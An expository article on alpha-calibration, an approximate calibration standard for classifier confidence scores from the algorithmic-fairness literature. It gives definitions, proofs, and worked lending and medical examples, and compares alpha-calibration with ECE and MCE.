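# Alpha-calibration: approximate calibration of a classifier's confidence on most of a population

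## Confidence values and exact calibration

Alpha-calibration is a standard for judging probability forecasts, in particular the probabilities that machine-learning classifiers attach to their predictions. It relaxes an older standard, calibration, which requires stated probabilities to match frequencies. For example, it should rain on 30 percent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced alpha-calibration in a 2017 paper on algorithmic fairness, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. The number alpha limits how far and how often the match between probabilities and frequencies may fail.

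### Confidence functions and true probabilities

A binary classifier gives each case one of two labels, 1 or 0, such as rain or no rain, or a loan repaid or in default. Most classifiers also compute a number between 0 and 1 for each case. The function $f$ that computes this number is called the confidence function, or predictor, and $v$ stands for any one of its values. Users tend to read the number as the probability that the label is 1, but training a classifier does not make this reading correct. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, write that without strong assumptions about the data, there is no basis for hoping that $f$ comes close to the real probability in each case.

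Each case has an outcome of 0 or 1. The true probability $p^*$ is the chance that the outcome is 1, given everything the predictor could know about the case. Suppose a bank knows an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and 90 percent of people with exactly that record repay. Then $p^* = 0.9$ for this applicant, even if the applicant later defaults. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines $p^*$ as the fraction of positive cases among all people with the same recorded features. Those people still differ from one another in ways the recorded features don't capture.

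Nobody observes $p^*$ directly. With detailed enough records, each person is unique and, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out, supplies at most one outcome. Some statisticians doubt that a single case has a probability at all. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) doubted that one could pick out a set of days "identical in all relevant respects" and take the frequency of rain among them as the true probability for each, or that two forecasters would agree on the set. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) concluded that individual risks make sense only relative to a stated body of information, and that one usually cannot compute them even then. The definition of $p^*$ is already relative to information, since a bank with richer records would face a different $p^*$ for the same applicant. The difficulty of computing individual risks matters less for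 calibration, because calibration uses only averages of $p^*$ over groups. In a large group of reasonably independent cases, the frequency of outcomes is usually close to that average.

### Perfect calibration

Take a population $S$ and collect all its members to whom $f$ gives the same value $v$. They form the level set

$$S_v = \{\, i \in S : f(i) = v \,\}.$$

The confidence function is perfectly calibrated on $S$ if, for every value $v$ it takes, the average of $p^*$ over $S_v$ equals $v$. Many authors instead write the condition in terms of outcomes, as $\Pr[y = 1 \mid f(x) = v] = v$. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) requires this for each $v$ that occurs with positive probability. The two conditions agree when the probability is over both the draw of the case and the draw of its outcome, because the chance that a random member of $S_v$ has outcome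 1 is the average of $p^*$ over $S_v$.

Suppose a forecaster announces a 30 percent chance of rain on 100 days. The available measurements support a true probability of 10 percent on 50 of those days and 50 percent on the other 50. The average is 30 percent, so the forecaster is calibrated on this level set, even though none of the days had a 30 percent chance of rain. A colleague who can tell the two kinds of day apart would announce 10 percent and 50 percent, and would also be perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that two calibrated forecasts can disagree about the same day without contradiction because they average over different level sets.

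Calibration lets a user act on a confidence value without adjusting it. Gopalan and Hu give the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one in the rain. If the probability of rain is $p$, the expected loss is $0.1(1-p)$ with the umbrella and $0.9p$ without it, so the umbrella is worth taking once $p$ reaches 0.1. If the forecast $f$ is calibrated and the user has no other information, applying the same threshold to $f$ is the best policy, even if $f$ differs from the true probability $p^*$ on individual days.

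### From rain forecasts to risk scores

The idea of calibration comes from meteorology. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces Hallenbeck's 1920 table of 123 rain forecasts, sorted by stated probability. For example, rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts (53 percent) that gave a probability between 40 and 49 percent.

Dawid's 1982 paper stated the criterion in a form that statisticians still quote. In a long, conceptually infinite run of forecasts, a forecaster is well calibrated if, among the days on which the stated probability of rain was close to some value, the proportion on which it rained matches that value. Plotting the proportion against the stated probability gives a calibration curve, which is the diagonal for a well-calibrated forecaster. The paper proves that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of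 probability, and who learns each day's result before making the next forecast, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. Dawid took this as a problem for the theory of coherence. The result doesn't undermine the criterion itself, which can be applied without knowing the true probability of rain.

Calibration became a fairness condition in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of rearrest. Angwin and colleagues argued that the tool was biased because it wrongly labelled African-American defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues formalized this property as calibration within groups, which requires that in each group, a fraction $v$ of the people with score $v$ are positive cases. They reason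 that if a score of 0.6 corresponded to different rates of positive cases in two groups, a judge who knew this would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

They then proved that this condition is hard to combine with the one the critics cared about, which they expressed as two demands. Positive cases should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should negative cases. All three demands can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same base rate, meaning the overall share of positive cases. An example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues shows the conflict. A forecaster gives every day in city A an 80 percent chance of rain and every day in city B a 20 percent chance, and over ten days it rains on eight in A and two in B. The forecasts match the frequencies in both cities. But the average forecast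 for dry days was 80 percent in A and 20 percent in B, and A's mayor might complain that the forecasts kept tourists away. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues side with calibration here, because nobody could have told A's dry days from its wet ones in advance.

### Confidence in the predicted label

"Confidence" has a second meaning in this literature, and the difference affects what calibration guarantees. Many classifiers report a predicted label and, as their confidence, the probability that this label is correct. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, convert $f$ to this form by predicting label 1 with confidence $f$ when $f$ is above 0.5, and label 0 with confidence $1 - f$ when $f$ is below 0.5. The label and confidence together carry the same information as $f$, but the confidence alone carries less, because $f$ values of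 0.8 and 0.2 both give a confidence of 0.8.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration for confidence in the predicted label: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. This check pools the level sets $S_v$ and $S_{1-v}$. Write $n_v$ for the size of $S_v$ and $r_v$ for its average true probability, and take $v$ above 0.5. The expected share of correct predictions in the pool is

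$$\frac{n_v\, r_v + n_{1-v}\,(1 - r_{1-v})}{n_v + n_{1-v}}.$$

If $f$ is perfectly calibrated, then $r_v = v$ and $1 - r_{1-v} = v$, so the whole expression equals $v$. Calibration of $f$ therefore implies calibration of the confidence in the predicted label. The converse fails, as a forecaster with this record shows:

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Predicted label | Correct predictions |
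|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 90 | rain | 90 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 30 | no rain | 70 |

The confidence is 0.8 on all 200 days and 160 predictions are correct, exactly 80 percent. But it rained on 90 percent of the days with an 80 percent forecast of rain and on 30 percent of the days with a 20 percent forecast. The forecaster understates the chance of rain by ten points in both groups, so the confidence is too low for predictions of rain and too high for predictions of dry weather, and the two errors cancel. The two kinds of calibration are therefore not equivalent under the formula of Silva Filho and colleagues, which conditions on the confidence but not the label, although they describe the two as equivalent when there are only two labels.

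The cancellation can be much larger. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) construct a medical example in which every patient receives a diagnosis with confidence 0.6. The diagnosis is right with probability 0.2 for half of the patients and always right for the other half. The average is 0.6, so the confidence counts as calibrated even though it doesn't match any patient's probability of a correct diagnosis. They found a milder case in a real image classifier with ten labels. Among its predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy matched the average confidence of 0.545 almost exactly, but accuracy was about 0.2 for one predicted label and about 0.9 for another. They propose grouping cases by predicted label as well as by confidence. With two labels, this amounts to using the level sets of $f$ again.

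### Calibration without accuracy

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces 30 percent every morning has a single level set, the whole year, whose average true probability is 0.3. Dawid made this observation in 1982, and it applies to any population. The base-rate predictor, which gives everyone the overall share of positive cases, is perfectly calibrated, and so is $p^*$.

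Gupta and colleagues show that a confidence function is perfectly calibrated exactly when the cases can be sorted into classes so that each case's confidence value equals the average outcome rate of its class. The base-rate predictor uses one class for everybody, $p^*$ uses the finest classes that the available information allows, and the other perfectly calibrated functions fall in between. Calibration alone is no reason to prefer one sorting over another.

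Measures of accuracy distinguish the two forecasters. Of the 100 days in the earlier example, half had a true probability of 0.1 and half 0.5. Announcing 0.3 every day gives an expected squared error of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ per day. Announcing the true probabilities gives 0.09 on the drier days and 0.25 on the others, or 0.17 on average. Statisticians have known since the 1960s that this kind of score splits into a calibration loss and a refinement loss, which comes from giving the same value to cases that turn out differently. Both forecasters have a calibration loss of zero, so the whole difference of 0.04 is refinement. A forecaster can also separate wet days from dry ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. This would happen to someone who announced 60 percent before every wet day and 40 percent before every dry one, because rain would follow the 60 percent forecasts every time.

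When the cases are people, a lack of refinement can harm them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that assigns every member of a disadvantaged group a score equal to the group's average repayment rate. The scores are perfectly calibrated on the group, but the lender still denies loans to the group's creditworthy members.

### Why exact calibration is out of reach

Even the base-rate predictor is perfectly calibrated only if one knows the base rate exactly, and a finite sample gives only an estimate. With 1,000 independent days and a true rate of 30 percent, the observed rate is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues' characterisation implies that every other calibrated function also needs exact averages, usually many of them, each from a smaller share of the data. They therefore conclude that perfect calibration is impossible in practice.

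Exact calibration is no easier to check. With only 15 days, chance alone moves Hallenbeck's figure by about 13 points, so 53 percent is weak evidence that forecasts in the forties were wrong. One fewer rainy day would have made it 47 percent. The problem is worse for a modern classifier, because its values vary continuously and hardly any two cases share one. Most level sets in the sample then contain a single case, whose outcome of 0 or 1 is almost no evidence about an average. Guo and colleagues conclude that the quantity in the definition cannot be computed from finitely many samples, and they group nearby values into bins instead. More data alone does not solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues prove that a method can guarantee even approximate calibration for every possible data distribution, with a margin of error that shrinks as the data grow, only if its output sorts the cases into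 a countable number of level sets.

Practical definitions therefore tolerate some error, and they differ in how large an error they allow, for how many people, and how they average it. Kleinberg and colleagues already had such a version in 2016, although Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the earlier definitions as exact. It requires that in every group and at every score, the expected number of positive cases lie within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of the number that the score implies. The error is thus relative, and nobody is exempt. Gupta and colleagues use two separate numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$. The gap between $f$ and the true rate may be at most $\varepsilon$, except on a share $\alpha$ of cases, where it can be any size. The summary measures common in machine learning also exempt nobody. Expected calibration error is the mean gap over the population, and maximum calibration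 error is the largest gap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues average within each level set but never across them, and they use a single number, alpha, for both the size of the error and the share of people exempt from it.

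## The definition of alpha-calibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define alpha-calibration for a confidence function $f$, a population $S$ and a tolerance $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The function is $\alpha$-calibrated on $S$ if there is a part $S' \subseteq S$ with $|S'| \ge (1-\alpha)|S|$ such that, for every $v$ in $[0,1]$,

$$\Bigl|\, \mathbb{E}_{i \sim S_v \cap S'} \bigl[ f(i) - p^*(i) \bigr] \Bigr| \le \alpha .$$

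The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{i \sim S_v \cap S'}$ denotes the average over the members of $S'$ to whom $f$ assigns $v$. Since $f(i) = v for all of them, the condition means that their average true probability is between $v - \alpha$ and $v + \alpha$. If nobody in $S'$ has the value $v$, the condition holds trivially.

The people in $S$ but outside $S'$ form the excluded fraction, which is at most a share $\alpha$ of $S$. The definition places no condition on them, so every one of them could have a confidence value of 1 and a true probability of 0. The definition requires only that a suitable $S'$ exist. Nobody has to find it, and the choice of $S'$ may depend on the unobserved true probabilities.

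With $\alpha = 0$, $S'$ is all of $S$ and the definition becomes perfect calibration. With $\alpha = 1$, $S'$ may be empty, so every function qualifies. A function that is $\alpha$-calibrated also meets the definition for any larger tolerance, because the same $S'$ still works. On a finite population, every confidence function therefore has a smallest alpha, which can serve as a measure of its miscalibration. Finding it means choosing $S'$ so that the larger of two numbers is as small as possible:

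$$\alpha_{\min} = \min_{S' \subseteq S} \; \max\left\{ \frac{|S \setminus S'|}{|S|},\;\; \max_v \bigl| v - r'_v \bigr| \right\},$$

where $r'_v$ is the average true probability of the people in $S'$ with value $v$.

### One number for two tolerances

The first number in the formula is a share of people and the second is a difference between probabilities. The definition weights them equally, though there is no natural way to convert one into the other. A predictor that is exact for 95 percent of patients and wildly wrong for the other 5 percent is therefore 0.05-calibrated, and so is one that understates every patient's risk by five percentage points. A hospital might find only the second predictor acceptable.

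Gupta and colleagues avoided this by using separate numbers for the error and the exempt share. *Omnipredictors* (2021) describes a similar version, in which the condition holds for all but a fraction $\beta$ of the population, but its preferred definition uses a single parameter that bounds an average error. *Scaffolding Sets* (2021) drops the exclusion and calls a predictor "$\alpha$-calibrated" only if the true rate in every level set is within $\alpha$ of $v$. The same term therefore names two standards, and a claim that a model is 0.05-calibrated is ambiguous unless the reader knows which one the writer means. The confusion is somewhat understandable, because Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, the conference version of the 2017 paper, introduce calibration informally without any exclusion and add the exclusion only in the formal definition.

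### One exclusion for all values

In the definition, $S'$ is chosen before $v$, so the same $S'$ must work for every $v$. At most $\alpha|S|$ people can therefore be excluded in total across all values of $v$.

If the order were reversed, each value $v$ could have its own $S'$, and any level set holding at most a share $\alpha$ of the population could be left out of the $S'$ for its value. A predictor with 25 level sets, each containing 4 percent of the people, would then count as 0.05-calibrated whatever its values were. Under the actual definition, only one of the 25 level sets can be left out completely, because two would make up 8 percent of the people.

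A stricter definition would require $S'$ to keep at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of each level set, so no level set could disappear. The actual definition limits only the total amount removed, all of which may come from a single level set.

### The version for confidence functions

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez restate the definition in terms of outcomes. Their cases are records $Z$, which contain the features available to the classifier and the human decision maker's own confidence. In the notation used here, $f$ satisfies $\alpha$-calibration with respect to a set $S$ of records if there is some $S' \subseteq S$ with $|S'| \ge (1-\alpha)|S|$ such that, for any $v$ in $[0,1]$,

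$$\bigl|\, P\bigl(Y = 1 \mid f(Z) = v,\; Z \in S'\bigr) - v \,\bigr| \le \alpha ,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome. As with perfect calibration, the versions in terms of outcomes and of true probabilities agree, provided that $S'$ is a set of records. A lender may leave out all applicants with a certain payment history, but it may not keep those who repaid and leave out those with the same history who defaulted.

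In a finite population where everyone counts equally, the size $|S|$ is the number of people in $S$. Counting fails in one of the proofs by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, which uses the whole interval from 0 to 1 as the feature space. The interval from 0 to 0.01 has as many points as the interval from 0 to 1, so a count would allow $S'$ to leave out nearly everybody. Size must therefore mean probability mass, the chance that a random case falls in the set. Length would work only if the cases were spread evenly over the interval. Another of their proofs also treats size as probability mass, since it turns a bound on the size of a kept set into a bound on the probability of falling outside it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues write the mass explicitly in the 2018 version, as $\Pr[i \in S'] \ge (1-\alpha)\Pr[i \in S]$.

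On a continuous space, a single confidence value may have probability zero. Conditional probabilities are then determined only up to a set of confidence values with total probability zero, so "for any $v$" has to mean "for almost every $v$ that occurs".

### A worked example

Suppose a lender's model gives each of 1,000 applicants one of five confidence values for repaying a loan. Applicants with the same value form a level set, and everyone in a level set has the same true probability of repaying.

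| Confidence value $v$ | People | True rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 250 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Because $p^*$ is constant within a level set, removing some of its members doesn't change the average of the rest. If a level set's gap is larger than $\alpha$, the only remedy is to remove all of its members.

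The smallest $\alpha$ that works is 0.05. For any smaller $\alpha$, $S'$ would have to exclude the 200 people with the value 0.7, because their gap is 0.05, but they are 20 percent of the population, which is more than $\alpha$ allows. At $\alpha = 0.05$, $S'$ can include them and everyone with a lower value. The 50 people with the value 0.9 have a gap of 0.30 and must be excluded, which is allowed because they are exactly 5 percent of the population.

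Both tolerances are at their limit here, so if the top group were larger and all the gaps stayed the same, alpha would rise with the group's share of the population. It would stop rising at 0.30, where keeping the group requires no larger an alpha than excluding it. But if the group stayed at 50 people and its true rate fell from 0.60 to zero, alpha would not change.

Under the definition in *Scaffolding Sets*, which exempts nobody, the smallest alpha for this model is 0.30. In a footnote, *Scaffolding Sets* calls its version for many groups "slightly stronger" than the original, but even with the whole population as the only group, its smallest alpha here is six times the original's. Requiring $S'$ to keep a fraction $1-\alpha$ of every level set would also give 0.30.

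### What the excluded fraction can hide

Suppose the lender grants a loan to every applicant with a confidence value above 0.85 and rejects everyone else. It makes 50 loans and expects 45 borrowers to repay. On average only 30 do, so 20 default instead of the expected 5. All 50 borrowers belong to the excluded fraction, so the figure of 0.05 describes only the applicants whom the lender rejected.

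This can easily happen, because people often use a classifier to pick out a few extreme cases. If a disease affects 1 patient in 100, a reasonable model will give very few patients a high score. Patients with scores above 0.5 may make up less than 5 percent of the total, so a model could be 0.05-calibrated even if none of them had the disease. Alpha constrains the scores of these patients only if it is smaller than their share of the total.

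The excluded people can also all belong to one community. If a group makes up 4 percent of the population, a 0.05-calibrated predictor may be wrong about all of its members. Because of such groups, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply the definition to each group separately. If $f$ is $\alpha$-calibrated on each of several groups that don't overlap, it is also $\alpha$-calibrated on their union, because one can keep the union of the kept parts. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use this fact in a proof. However, $\alpha$-calibration on the whole population does not imply $\alpha$-calibration on each group. For example, the applicants with the value 0.9, taken as a population of their own, have a smallest alpha of 0.30.

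None of this was the purpose of the exclusion. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give only "technical reasons" for it: a learner has a small sample and must round its confidence values. Their binned version of the definition has a narrower exclusion, which covers only bins with few people. They do not argue that 5 percent of a population matters less than the rest. Anyone who reports an alpha for a real system could remove much of the problem by also reporting which confidence values the exclusion applies to.

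### Error relative to the level set

The definition compares $v$ with an average over the people who received $v$. The error is thus relative to the level set, and its size doesn't depend on how many people the level set contains. One could instead weight the gap by the level set's share of the population and require, for every $v$,

$$\frac{|S_v|}{|S|}\,\bigl|v - r_v\bigr| \le \alpha ,$$

where $r_v$ is the average true probability in $S_v$. This is an absolute bound, and it looks reasonable because an error that affects few people does little damage overall. In the lender's example, the largest of these products is $0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.015$, for the top group.

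Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reject the absolute bound because a badly calibrated predictor can satisfy it by using many different values. Suppose a predictor uses 1,000 values, each for 0.1 percent of the population, and every value is wrong by 0.5. For example, people with the value 0.9 have a true probability of 0.4, and people with the value 0.2 have a true probability of 0.7. Each value's share of the population times its error is $0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.0005$, so the predictor passes the absolute bound with a tolerance of 0.0005. With a million values, it would pass with a tolerance a thousand times smaller. Under alpha-calibration, any level set that $S'$ keeps has a gap of 0.5, so the smallest alpha is 0.5, which matches the predictor's error.

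Adding up the products also closes the loophole. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) measures each group's error by taking the absolute bias at each value, multiplying it by how often that value occurs, and summing over all values. If the whole population is the only group, the 1,000 errors of 0.0005 add up to 0.5.

*Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) keeps the weighting by probability and does so deliberately, on the reasoning that a predictor should be accurate on average once one adds up the contributions of different sets. Its definition uses a class of functions $w$ that select cases by their features and their confidence value. When each case has a single label, the condition for each $w$ is

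$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\, w(f(x), x)\,(y - f(x)) \,\bigr]\bigr| \le \alpha .$$

Whether this rules out the predictor with 1,000 values depends on the class. If each $w$ selects a single level set, the predictor still passes with a tolerance of 0.0005. If some $w$ selects everyone with a value below 0.5, the errors in that half all have the same sign and add up to 0.25.

*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) connects the two approaches. One of its definitions allows an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in each level set and exempts level sets whose share of the population is below $\gamma$. The other, multicalibration on average, has no exemptions but bounds only the average error over level sets, so its guarantee is weaker for smaller level sets. The second definition implies the first if the average error is at most $\varepsilon\gamma$. A level set with a share of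 at least $\gamma$ contributes at least $\gamma$ times its own error to the average, so its error cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. For example, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 in every level set that holds at least 5 percent of the population requires a much smaller bound on the average, 0.0025.

A relative bound requires the same precision for a level set of three people as for one of 300, but no realistic sample can determine the true rate among three people. Small level sets therefore have to be exempt. The absolute bound exempts each of them separately, with no limit on how many people they contain in total. Alpha-calibration pairs the relative bound with an exclusion that limits this total to a fraction $\alpha$ of the population.

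Alpha-calibration applies the same tolerance at every $v$, which is generous for rare events. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a group with a confidence value of 0.01 passes even if its true rate is 0.06, six times the stated value. In the approximate condition of Kleinberg and colleagues, the permitted error scales with the score, so a relative tolerance of 5 percent would require a rate between 0.0095 and 0.0105.

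### Accuracy in expectation

A weaker property than calibration ignores the level sets and looks only at the overall average. A function $f$ is $\alpha$-accurate in expectation on $S$ if

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{i \sim S}[\,f(i) - p^*(i)\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha .$$

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that $\alpha$-calibration implies accuracy in expectation with tolerance $2\alpha$. To prove this, let $\beta \le \alpha$ be the share of $S$ that lies outside $S'$, and split the average into two parts:

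$$\mathbb{E}_{S}[f - p^*] = (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{S'}[f - p^*] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{S \setminus S'}[f - p^*].$$

The average over $S'$ is a weighted average of the averages over its level sets. Each of those lies between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, so their weighted average does too. Outside $S'$ the definition guarantees nothing, but $f$ and $p^*$ both lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 1 in size. Therefore

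$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{S}[f - p^*]\,\bigr| \le (1-\beta)\alpha + \beta = \alpha + \beta(1-\alpha) \le 2\alpha - \alpha^2 \le 2\alpha .$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, the sharper bound $2\alpha - \alpha^2$ is 0.0975, and a predictor can reach it. Let 5 percent of people have a confidence value of 1 and a true probability of 0, and let everyone else have a value of 0.5 and a true probability of 0.45. The predictor is 0.05-calibrated, and its average prediction is too high by $0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0975$.

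With separate tolerances $\varepsilon$ for the error and $\beta$ for the exclusion, the same argument gives $\varepsilon + \beta$. *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (2021) has a parallel result for a different problem, comparing two probability distributions on the cells of a partition. One of the distributions may give a cell almost no probability, so the paper's definition allows two exceptional sets, one small under each distribution. This definition implies an average accuracy of $\alpha + 2\beta$.

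The lender's model does far better on this measure than the bound requires. Its average confidence is 0.39 and the average true probability is 0.3905. The top group has 15 fewer expected repayments than its confidence values imply, and the other four groups together have 15.5 more. These errors nearly cancel, so the average does not show whether the model's confidence is accurate for the 50 applicants who get loans.

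A predictor can be accurate in expectation without being even roughly calibrated. Suppose everyone's true probability is 0.5, and a predictor assigns 0 to half of the population and 1 to the other half. Its average is right, but it is off by 0.5 on every level set, so the smallest alpha for which it is alpha-calibrated is 0.5. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues object to such a predictor because it artificially treats similar people differently, and they introduce calibration as a remedy.

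The proof also gives a bound for a single level set. If $S_v$ holds a share $s \ge \alpha$ of the population, at most a fraction $\alpha/s$ of its members can be outside $S'$. Applying the same steps to $S_v$ gives

$$|v - r_v| \le \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\alpha}{s} .$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, the true rate in a level set that holds half of the population is within 0.145 of $v$. For a level set with 20 percent of the population, the bound is 0.2875. At 5 percent, the bound is 1, which gives no information about the true rate. Someone who knows that a predictor is 0.05-calibrated, but not which people $S'$ leaves out, cannot rely on a stronger bound for a given confidence value.

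### Exclusion inside a level set

In the lender's example, $S'$ included or excluded whole level sets. The definition allows any subset, so $S'$ may also contain only some of the people in a level set. This can lower alpha if true probabilities vary within the level set.

Suppose a predictor gives everyone the value 0.5 when the overall true rate is 0.6. Its calibration curve is a single point with a gap of 0.1. If everyone's true probability is 0.6, any part of the population also averages 0.6, so excluding people does not reduce the gap, and the smallest alpha is 0.1.

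Now suppose that $p^*$ is 1 for 60 percent of people and 0 for the other 40 percent. The overall rate is still 0.6, but $S'$ can leave out people whose true probability is 1, which is the quickest way to bring the average down. If it leaves out a share $\beta$ of the population, the gap that remains is

$$\frac{0.6 - \beta}{1 - \beta} - 0.5 = \frac{0.1 - 0.5\beta}{1 - \beta} .$$

The gap shrinks as $\beta$ grows, so the best choice is to use the whole budget, $\beta = \alpha$. The smallest alpha is the point where the remaining gap equals $\alpha$:

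$$0.1 - 0.5\alpha = \alpha(1-\alpha), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha^2 - 1.5\alpha + 0.1 = 0 .$$

The relevant solution is $\alpha = (1.5 - \sqrt{1.85})/2 \approx 0.07$. In a population of 1,000, removing 70 of the 600 people with $p^* = 1$ leaves 530 such people out of 930, a rate of just under 0.57.

The two populations have the same predictor, the same true rate and the same calibration curve, but their smallest alphas are 0.10 and about 0.07. The calibration curve and the sizes of the level sets therefore do not determine alpha, which also depends on how true probabilities vary among people with the same confidence value. And since $p^*$ is relative to the available information, alpha can change when neither the predictions nor the outcomes do. If a bank cannot tell its applicants apart from its records, the true probability might be 0.6 for all of them. If it then obtained richer records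 that showed exactly who would repay, the same predictor's alpha would fall from 0.10 to about 0.07. The same change occurs when realised outcomes replace true probabilities, as in observable calibration, because every case then counts as a 0 or a 1.

When the whole population shares one value, the gap is the error of the overall average, which the previous proof bounds by $2\alpha - \alpha^2$. So even if we cut through the level set, $\alpha$ must be more than half the gap.

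With several level sets the effect can be much larger, because everyone left out of $S'$ can come from a single level set. Suppose a test assigns a risk of 0 to 100 out of 1,000 patients, but 10 of those 100 are certain to fall ill and the other 90 are certain to stay healthy. The test assigns the remaining 900 patients their exact risk. Leaving out the 10 patients makes the rest of the level set exact and removes 1 percent of the population, so the test is 0.01-calibrated even though 10 percent of the patients with a stated risk of 0 fall ill.

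A stricter definition would require $S'$ to keep or remove whole level sets. Alpha would then depend only on the calibration curve and the sizes of the level sets. It would be the smallest number $t$ such that the level sets with a gap larger than $t$ contain at most a fraction $t$ of the population. The lender's model would still have an alpha of 0.05, and the predictor that gives everyone 0.5 would have an alpha of 0.10 in both populations. For the medical test, keeping the 100 patients means accepting a gap of 0.10, and removing them excludes 10 percent of the population, so alpha would be 0.10 instead of 0.01.

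The stricter alpha can be no larger than about the square root of the original one, when that is small. Suppose $f$ is $\alpha$-calibrated under the original definition, and take a level set with a gap larger than some $t > \alpha$. To bring its gap down to $\alpha$, $S'$ must leave out more than a fraction $(t-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of its members. Since $S'$ leaves out at most a share $\alpha$ of the population in total, the level sets with gaps larger than $t$ can hold at most a share $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(t-\alpha)$. This share equals $t$ when

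$$t\,(t - \alpha) = \alpha(1 - \alpha),$$

which for small $\alpha$ gives $t \approx \sqrt{\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 0.01$ the exact solution is about 0.105, so the medical test comes close to the worst case.

The choice between the definitions also matters to someone who sees only the confidence values. If $S'$ removes whole level sets, the model's provider can publish a list of values to distrust, such as 0.9 for the lender. No such list exists if $S'$ cuts through a level set. The 10 patients outside $S'$ have the same stated risk as the 90 inside it, so a doctor who reads a risk of 0 cannot tell whether her patient is in $S'$.

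## Comparison with average and maximum calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Gopalan and Hu call "arguably the most popular metric". For each confidence value $v$, let $s_v$ be the share of the population in the level set $S_v$, and let $r_v$ be the average true probability there. ECE is the average gap between $v$ and $r_v$, with each level set weighted by its share:

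$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_v s_v\,|v - r_v| .$$

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap at any value that occurs:

$$\mathrm{MCE} = \max_{v:\, s_v > 0} |v - r_v| .$$

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) credits both definitions to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. Researchers were estimating ECE before then, and *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) cites examples by Miller and Sanders from 1962 and 1963.

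A family of measures connects the two. For any $q \ge 1$,

$$\mathrm{ECE}_q = \Bigl( \sum_v s_v\,|v - r_v|^q \Bigr)^{1/q} .$$

$\mathrm{ECE}_q$ with $q = 1$ is ECE. A higher power gives large gaps more weight, so $\mathrm{ECE}_q$ never falls as $q$ rises, and Gupta and Ramdas treat MCE as the case $q = \infty$. In their example, a predictor assigns 0.2 to 90 percent of cases, whose true rate is 0.3, and 0.8 to the rest, whose true rate is 0.6. ECE is 0.11, $\mathrm{ECE}_2$ is about 0.114 and MCE is 0.2. If true probabilities do not vary within a level set, the smallest alpha for which the predictor is alpha-calibrated is 0.1.

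### The lender's model under each measure

The lender's model from the previous section has gaps of 0.02 to 0.05 at four of its five confidence values. At the fifth, 0.9, the gap is 0.30, but only 50 of the 1,000 applicants have that value.

| Measure | Lender's model | What it tells a user |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed error | −0.0005 | The model predicts 390 repayments, and the true probabilities imply 390.5 |
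| ECE | 0.0465 | The average applicant's level set is off by 4.65 percentage points |
| Smallest alpha | 0.05 | Without some 5 percent of applicants, no level set is off by more than 5 points |
| $\mathrm{ECE}_2$ | 0.0753 | As ECE, but with extra weight on the 50 applicants at 0.9 |
| MCE | 0.30 | No level set is off by more than 30 points |

The signed error is enough for an investor who holds loans to all 1,000 applicants and cares only about the total. Anyone who treats applicants differently according to their confidence values needs one of the other measures. ECE averages absolute errors, so overestimates at one confidence value can't offset underestimates at another. But it doesn't show how the error is spread, because a model that was off by 4.65 points for everyone would have the same ECE. MCE gives the size of the worst error but not the number of people it affects.

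The measures are also sensitive to different changes. If none of the top 50 applicants could repay, MCE would rise to 0.90 and ECE to 0.0765, but alpha would stay at 0.05. If the model instead were perfectly calibrated at the three lowest values, ECE would fall to 0.025, but alpha and MCE would not change.

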